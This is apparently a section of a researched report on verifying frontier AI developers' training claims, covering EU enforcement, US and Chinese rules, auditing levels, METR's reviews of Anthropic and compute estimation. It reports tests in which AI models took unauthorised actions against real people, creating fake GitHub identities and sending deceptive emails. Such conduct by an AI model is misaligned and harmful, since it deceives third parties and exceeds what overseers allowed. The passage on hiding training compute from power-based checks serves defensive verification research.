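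The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the 2026 amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July. The amendments gave the AI Office power to inspect certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, remotely or on the company's premises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, do not provide for such inspections, so officials could enter a company's offices to examine its chatbot without express authority to examine the training run behind it.

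The amendments left the 10^25 threshold, the notification procedure and the main powers over models unchanged. They made the Commission responsible for assessing, with advice from the Board, whether the codes of practice cover developers' obligations, and for publishing the result. They also require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

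Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that fails to answer a request or refuses access to a model, so a developer cannot reduce its possible fine by keeping examiners out.

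The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond before imposing a fine. The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to act, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. It can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information. These long periods matter for training claims because evidence that a figure was false may emerge only when an employee leaves the company or a lawsuit reveals internal documents.

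In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argued in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them. The Commission's powers took effect four months later, so the Commission no longer has to accept a developer's first answer, and a company that lies in response to a request risks a large fine. But the Commission still has no independent technical means of verification, because its powers do not give it any measurement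 of a training run that the developer did not supply.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Developers had to comply with the Act from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still regards these talks as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for when they are not enough.

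Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the authorities, dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. The office asked developers about the general obligations and put additional questions to those whose models pose systemic risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the European Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the summary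 form or had ignored its informal questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

Some of the questions followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office contacted the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

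The requests show that the Commission will not always rely on voluntary disclosure. The subjects made public were security, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright, and the missing data summaries were the item most closely related to training. None of these accounts describes the AI Office checking a compute figure, evaluating a model under Article 92 or imposing a fine. It is therefore still unknown how well the Office could check a disputed claim about a training run.

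### United States

The United States had its own reporting duty for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training above a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the order also required reports on large clusters, defined as those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A regulator could have compared a developer's account of its training with what was known about the machines, a check that the EU notification does not allow. Nobody established how accurate or complete such reports would be if a company tried to deceive the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the accord on outside audits that his administration reached in September 2026 is voluntary.

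California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have begun to do so. The total includes later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and issue a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also summarize the risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to the state. This requirement applies to some cases that the EU definition leaves uncertain.

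The compute figure determines who has to comply with SB 53, but the law does not require companies to publish it. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false compute figure would seem to break this rule only if it formed part of such a statement. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but does not set up inspections of training runs.

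New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the agreed changes, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

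In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Federal bills that have not become law include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development, and a proposal by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, the senators' proposal would create an AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

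### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public and set no compute threshold. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the authorities review large language models before the public can use them. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and to provide technical help.

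The company or an assessor it hires does much of the checking. Guidance from February 2024 told developers to have people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent of those items had to be free of prohibited content. This tests the data itself, whereas the EU's documentation duty does not require an outsider to do so. But the test cannot show that a category of text is absent. If one item in 1,000 were prohibited, a sample of 4,000 would contain about four prohibited items, and the dataset would pass because up to 160 are allowed.

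## Who examines the evidence: public institutes and outside auditors

Public institutes and private external auditors now check on frontier developers. The institutes mainly see the models that developers let them test, and learn little about how the developers trained them. Auditors get access to a developer's records, which may include training records, and sometimes to its offices, but usually on terms that the developer has negotiated. In Britain and the United States, both institutes and auditors need the developer's consent, unlike the experts whom the European Commission can appoint under the AI Act.

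### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023 to find out what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. In 2025 the institute said its annual budget was about £66 million, and in October 2026 the government added £120 million. More money pays for more tests but doesn't give the institute a right to see a model or its training records.

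Developers that cooperate can let the institute run tests that a customer could not. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes July cybersecurity tests in which the institute switched off important safeguards and gave the models internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. In response, the institute is building stronger network controls.

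Those tests revealed behaviour that someone using the finished product might never have seen. But the researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. Part of the cause may lie in training, and an examiner would need the developer's records to investigate that.

The institute depends on Washington too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their main competitors are American. The Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story that relays a Telegraph report of 11 October. American developers can share models with the institute again, but they don't have to, and another request from Washington could stop them.

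The institute's remit also includes work on technical standards. For training claims, such standards could be more useful than further tests, because two examiners who count compute differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same run. A dedicated British verification team is still only a proposal.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) describes them as renegotiated versions of Biden-era agreements.

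One proposed framework would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. In comments on it, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, noted that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If five developers each released six models a year and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would have to run two or three evaluations at a time, all year, to keep models from being released unevaluated.

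In the same comments, the think tank questions whether private assessors should do the work at all. With only about five frontier developers, it argues, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That argument is stronger for testing models than for examining training records, since a public body would need a large staff to follow five companies' training year-round. It would also need the companies to trust it with their secrets.

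### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump created a second federal route, for models with advanced hacking abilities, through Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. National security agencies design a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after industry objected. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot approve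 or block a launch.

Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. Its tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

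The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models with published weights appear to fall outside it. During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail, and limit its use by the developer's own employees. Most oversight schemes do not restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

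Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. That makes sense for a hacking test, since attackers would use the finished model. But checkpoints are useful evidence for verifying a training claim, because an examiner with only the final weights cannot see how they changed during the run.

Critics object to the secrecy and to the concentration of power. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such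 as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. The Defense Department would appoint the centres, and the NSA is part of that department, so her proposal protects better against a developer's influence than against the government's.

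Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency where people can see and question it. Either reform would make the hacking tests more trustworthy, but the order would still not require a developer to prove anything about its training.

### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the federal arrangement that comes closest to training. Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control to which they committed themselves:

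- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

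The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the White House's statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards.

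The third layer gives the auditor a reason to look at training, because the controls are supposed to operate during training. But an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its training runs for dangerous abilities without checking how many operations a run used or what data went into it. The accord is two pages long and leaves each company to settle the details with the auditor it hires.

Those details include what the auditor may see. Two companies could both hire auditors, but one could offer a few weeks of questions to a finished model while the other opens its training logs. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord gives the public no right to read them. Stan also observes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

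The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it. For now, the main pressure on a company is the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding, while Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

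### How much an audit can establish

External audits of AI companies can differ greatly in how much confidence they deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At the lowest level, the auditor largely relies on the company's own statements. At the highest, the auditor assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. The last column of the table below applies the paper's descriptions of the levels to claims about training.

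| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about training | What the audit could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's own statements about how it trained the model | The company made the claim, and nothing the auditor saw plainly contradicts it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, records of how the company divided up its compute, parts of the training data | The sampled records agree with the claim |
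| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, a full account of compute use, the training data | The company did no undisclosed run above an agreed size, if the monitoring works |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, signed reports from chips, short-notice inspections | The claim holds even if the company tried hard to deceive the auditors |

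In the earlier example, a developer says it trained a model with less than 10^26 FLOP and no texts about dangerous pathogens. An AAL-1 auditor can question several versions of the model and interview staff, but will learn about the training only from what the company has written. At AAL-2, the auditor can compare a sample of logs with the records of which teams used which chips. If the records show 100,000 chips busy for two months and the developer declared only half that much computation, it would have to explain the difference. The auditor might also find a text about dangerous pathogens in a sample of the training data, but a sample without one would not prove that the rest of the data has none.

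Brundage and colleagues state that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect undisclosed training runs. The auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A developer could do part of the training on another cluster, leave that cluster out of the records, and still pass the audit.

AAL-3 is therefore the first level that could support a claim about everything a developer trained. It relies on compute accounting, which means tracking all the developer's computing power so that a large hidden run would leave a gap in the accounts. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging, and warn that a very skeptical party still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, because someone could have compromised the monitoring equipment or the chip supply. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including possible cooperation between the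 United States and China. It would use several audit teams that share no dependencies, and would pay whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for compute.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level could establish that a developer had kept to a limit on training, so an international agreement on such limits would need AAL-3 and AAL-4, which don't exist yet.

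The dates and costs are the writers' rough estimates. Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for audits. That is a reason for caution about their estimates of when auditors will be ready. It matters less for their account of what each level of audit would miss, because that account makes the cheaper audits harder to sell.

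The paper also explains how an accurate audit can mislead. A developer has many models, including unfinished ones, internal tools and versions for particular customers. An auditor might examine the best-known product, find it well controlled, and never hear of a riskier model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and recommend auditing the company as a whole.

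Deeper access puts the developer's secrets at more risk. One proposed safeguard, borrowed from company mergers, is a "clean team" that reads confidential files on behalf of colleagues who must not see them. Auditors could also work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Refusal would then have some consequences even where no law requires access.

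### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced the best-documented outside reviews. In a pilot in February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies held back nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. Later in the year, METR examined Anthropic more closely.

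Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from its models was low, partly because the training processes that produced them were "somewhat unlikely" to have made them broadly misaligned without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

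They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had left out of the public one led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

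Even limited access was therefore useful, since nobody who read only the public report could have reached that last conclusion. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but they could not check the training logs to see whether the description of the training was complete. The review resembles AAL-1, except that the reviewers had a fuller document and did not test the models themselves.

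Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check before publication. Readers have only METR's word for this, but METR has criticised Anthropic's reports before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR later published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report.

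In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would instead see the sensitive material and publish reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

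METR published two results of deeper access on 5 November. One was its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the reviewers read a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. They agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about such automation, so an outside opinion on it matters beyond Anthropic.

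The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

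That table lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Rival developers or governments relying on a training claim would want a second examiner to see the full evidence, as would happen at the two highest assurance levels.

METR reviewed claims about risk and did not try to certify how much compute a model had used or what data it was trained on. A team with employee-like access might be able to attempt that, but six people would have to choose carefully which records to trace.

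### Britain's attempt to build an auditing profession

If all six signatories hire serious auditors, they will compete for a small number of people. The British government had begun to address the wider shortage in September 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. "Assurance" means checking that an AI system does what its makers claim. The roadmap favours professional certification for the people who do this work, and a consortium of interested parties is to work out what skills they need and what information companies should give them.

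The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new methods. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would pay for roughly a dozen AAL-2 audits, so it can support research on tools but not a programme of frontier audits. The roadmap covers AI products across the economy, and most firms in that market will never examine a frontier training run.

Its work on information access could still help, because a company would find it harder to justify withholding its training logs if a recognised professional standard listed them as necessary. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, also has a centre for AI measurement. Training claims depend on measured quantities such as compute and energy, so auditors will need agreed methods like those a measurement institute develops for other industries. Certification and better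 measurement would make auditors more competent, but auditors would still depend on the companies that hire them.

### When the developer pays

An auditor whose fee depends on a favourable result is compromised, and existing standards for AI evaluation already prohibit such fees. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fixed fee is not enough. An auditor may still expect to lose the next contract or its access to the company if its report is harsh. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

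The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each, which is above both limits. It could take on other work to reduce their share, or the profession could accept a higher limit for AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary but don't name one.

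The paper's proposed rules would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also restrict consulting for the same client and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. These rules could, if applied strictly, exclude many of the people who understand frontier training best, since many of them have worked for the developers and own shares. The paper therefore suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

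The paper recommends that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3, and calls for progress towards alternative payment arrangements by the end of 2026. It also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company accounts after the Enron fraud. This body could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials. At AAL-3 it would also receive their unredacted reports, so someone other than the developer and its auditor could judge whether a published conclusion was justified.

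The September accord adopts none of this. It requires an "independent" auditor, but each company hires its own, and the deadline leaves little time to arrange another source of payment.

An auditor can also depend on a company in ways that aren't financial. SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a newsletter published before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's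 equipment. This protects confidential data, but the company could end the work by closing an account.

METR's reviews in October and November weaken the first objection, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. The reviews do not resolve the objection about authority. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the officials whom banking supervisors place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those officials, whereas Anthropic can still end METR's access. The accord would then only require Anthropic to hire another auditor.

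## Measuring how much computing was used

An auditor with access to a developer's records still has to work out from them how much computing a training run used, so that the total can be compared with a legal threshold. Developers estimate this total because no instrument displays it. They can start from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

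### Two estimates of one run

The estimate from the model is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads during training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic that each parameter requires for each token. To predict the next token, the chip multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameter. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes, so it adds four more.

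A hypothetical dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token, has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate from the hardware is

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together they do 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second and need 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, to finish the run. The cluster is a realistic size: Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

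This run passes both EU thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but not California's 10^26. EU developers must estimate their compute to within 30 per cent and keep records of how they did so, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). With that margin, the run could have used anywhere from 4.2 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same duties would apply throughout that range. The margin matters only close to a threshold. For example, a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, in which case it should have notified the Commission.

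An examiner learns most by making both estimates, because they rely on different records. If the developer reports 20 trillion tokens but the job logs show that the cluster was busy for 120 days, the hardware estimate is 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.3 × 10^25 more than the estimate from the token count. That difference would be enough to train a second model above the EU's higher threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as repeating work after crashes, but would have to show that it was true.

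Utilisation is the easiest figure to dispute. A chip can be busy almost all the time and still do less than half the arithmetic it could, because it spends much of that time waiting for data. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* mentions accelerator utilisation "often approaching 80%". Using that figure in the formula would double the result, so a rule has to define utilisation.

Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, it ranges from 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, a factor of 32. Integer operations are not floating-point operations, so a rule that counts only floating-point operations would miss them. The lapsed US reporting order avoided that loophole by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

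### Disputes over what counts

The formulas are simple once everyone agrees which work to count. The Commission takes a broad view, requiring developers to count the computing that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including pretraining, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work that makes the model more capable, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The annex also contains worked examples, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* by the law firm BCLP.

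The hypothetical cases below show how much the choice can matter. They use the 500-billion-parameter model and the 20,000-chip cluster except where the table gives other figures.

| Work in dispute | Invented case | Narrow count (FLOP) | Broad count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model writes 10 trillion tokens of trial answers and learns from a tenth of them | 3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
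| Synthetic data | The model writes 5 trillion tokens to train its successor | 0 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Distillation | A model with 20 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens that the large model wrote | 2.4 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned run | The developer trains for 30 days, discards the result and starts again | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Sparse model | A model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, and reads 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

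In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program or person grades the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing an attempt needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, but the model may write far more attempts than it learns from. In the table, writing the attempts takes 10^25 FLOP and learning from them takes only 3 × 10^24, so a developer that applied 6ND to the tokens the model learned from would miss most of the reinforcement learning compute. Even the broad count adds only about a fifth to the original 6 × 10^25, which is less than the permitted error.

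Synthetic data raises the same problem when a developer buys it from another company. The Commission's guidance counts the computing used to produce the data, but the developer may not know how much that was.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The narrow count in the table covers only the small model's own training. Adding the computing used to generate text with the large model raises the total to about 2.2 × 10^24, still well below the EU's higher threshold. The total exceeds that threshold only if it also includes the large model's training. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that smaller variants of a general-purpose model remain general-purpose under the guidelines. The basic duties therefore apply to the small model, but this doesn't by itself settle whether it poses systemic risk.

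Read literally, a rule that counts computing that contributed to the released model would exclude an abandoned training run, because the developer doesn't keep the model it produced. The run would be excluded even if the developer learned from it how to succeed the next time. If the rule is meant to limit research, the failed run may matter as much as the successful one.

Sparse models cause a different kind of error. They route each token through a few of many specialised parts, called experts, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. N in the formula should therefore count only the parameters in use, so the lower figure in the table is correct. An outsider who knows only the advertised size would overestimate the computing used twentyfold and wrongly conclude that the run had passed California's threshold. The correct figure is so close to 10^25 that a 30 per cent error could put the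 estimate on either side of it.

### Chip counts and electricity

An inventory of chips sets an upper limit on how much computing an operator could have done. Running at peak speed for 87 days, 20,000 chips could do 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and they could not exceed that unless the operator switched to a faster number format. An inspector can compare the chips in the racks with invoices and serial numbers. However, the limit is well above the declared 6 × 10^25 operations, so the operator could have done another large run in the same period.

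Electricity use can narrow the range. If each chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster draws 28 megawatts and uses about 58 gigawatt-hours in 87 days. In 120 days, it would use about 81. The examiner has to know the hardware to make this conversion. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* gives 190 to 230 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system, which works out to about 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips.

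A developer that wants to cheat can make the conversion from energy to computing unreliable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used per operation on an A100. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. A meter records only total energy, so a few high-energy operations can produce the same reading as many low-energy ones.

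Their upper limit on hidden work follows from a simple budget:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one could use. The overhead is the power the machine draws for anything other than computing, which the operator can also vary. For declared work in a 16-bit format, the team measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit work could use as little as 0.51. If the verifier allowed for the highest energy use and the operator ran its declared work at the lowest, the operator would save enough energy on each declared operation to run about two hidden ones.

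Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, leaving 58 per cent for hidden work. 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as the declared format, so the hidden work could equal 116 per cent of what the whole machine could do in that format.

That figure is a cautious upper limit, since an operator may be unable to arrange all the favourable conditions at once. But the researchers also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41 per cent. On the example cluster, this would be about 6 × 10^25 operations, as much as the entire declared run. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose the other restrictions the researchers consider, the limit falls to 5.9 per cent, or about 9 × 10^24 operations. The percentages come from one older chip, using its own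 energy counter, so they are only a rough guide to a modern cluster. They also hold only if the declared work really took place.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining the methods, an approach they call compute accounting. The verifier would confirm a sample of the declared jobs by repeating them on trusted chips, add up the computing that all the declared jobs required, and compare the total with an estimate based on the power readings.

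### Telling training from other work

Training and inference can use similar amounts of electricity, but their power draw varies differently over time. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a common AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned to sort these recordings reached the 97 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier on models left out of its training data. The most useful sign of training was a noticeable drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

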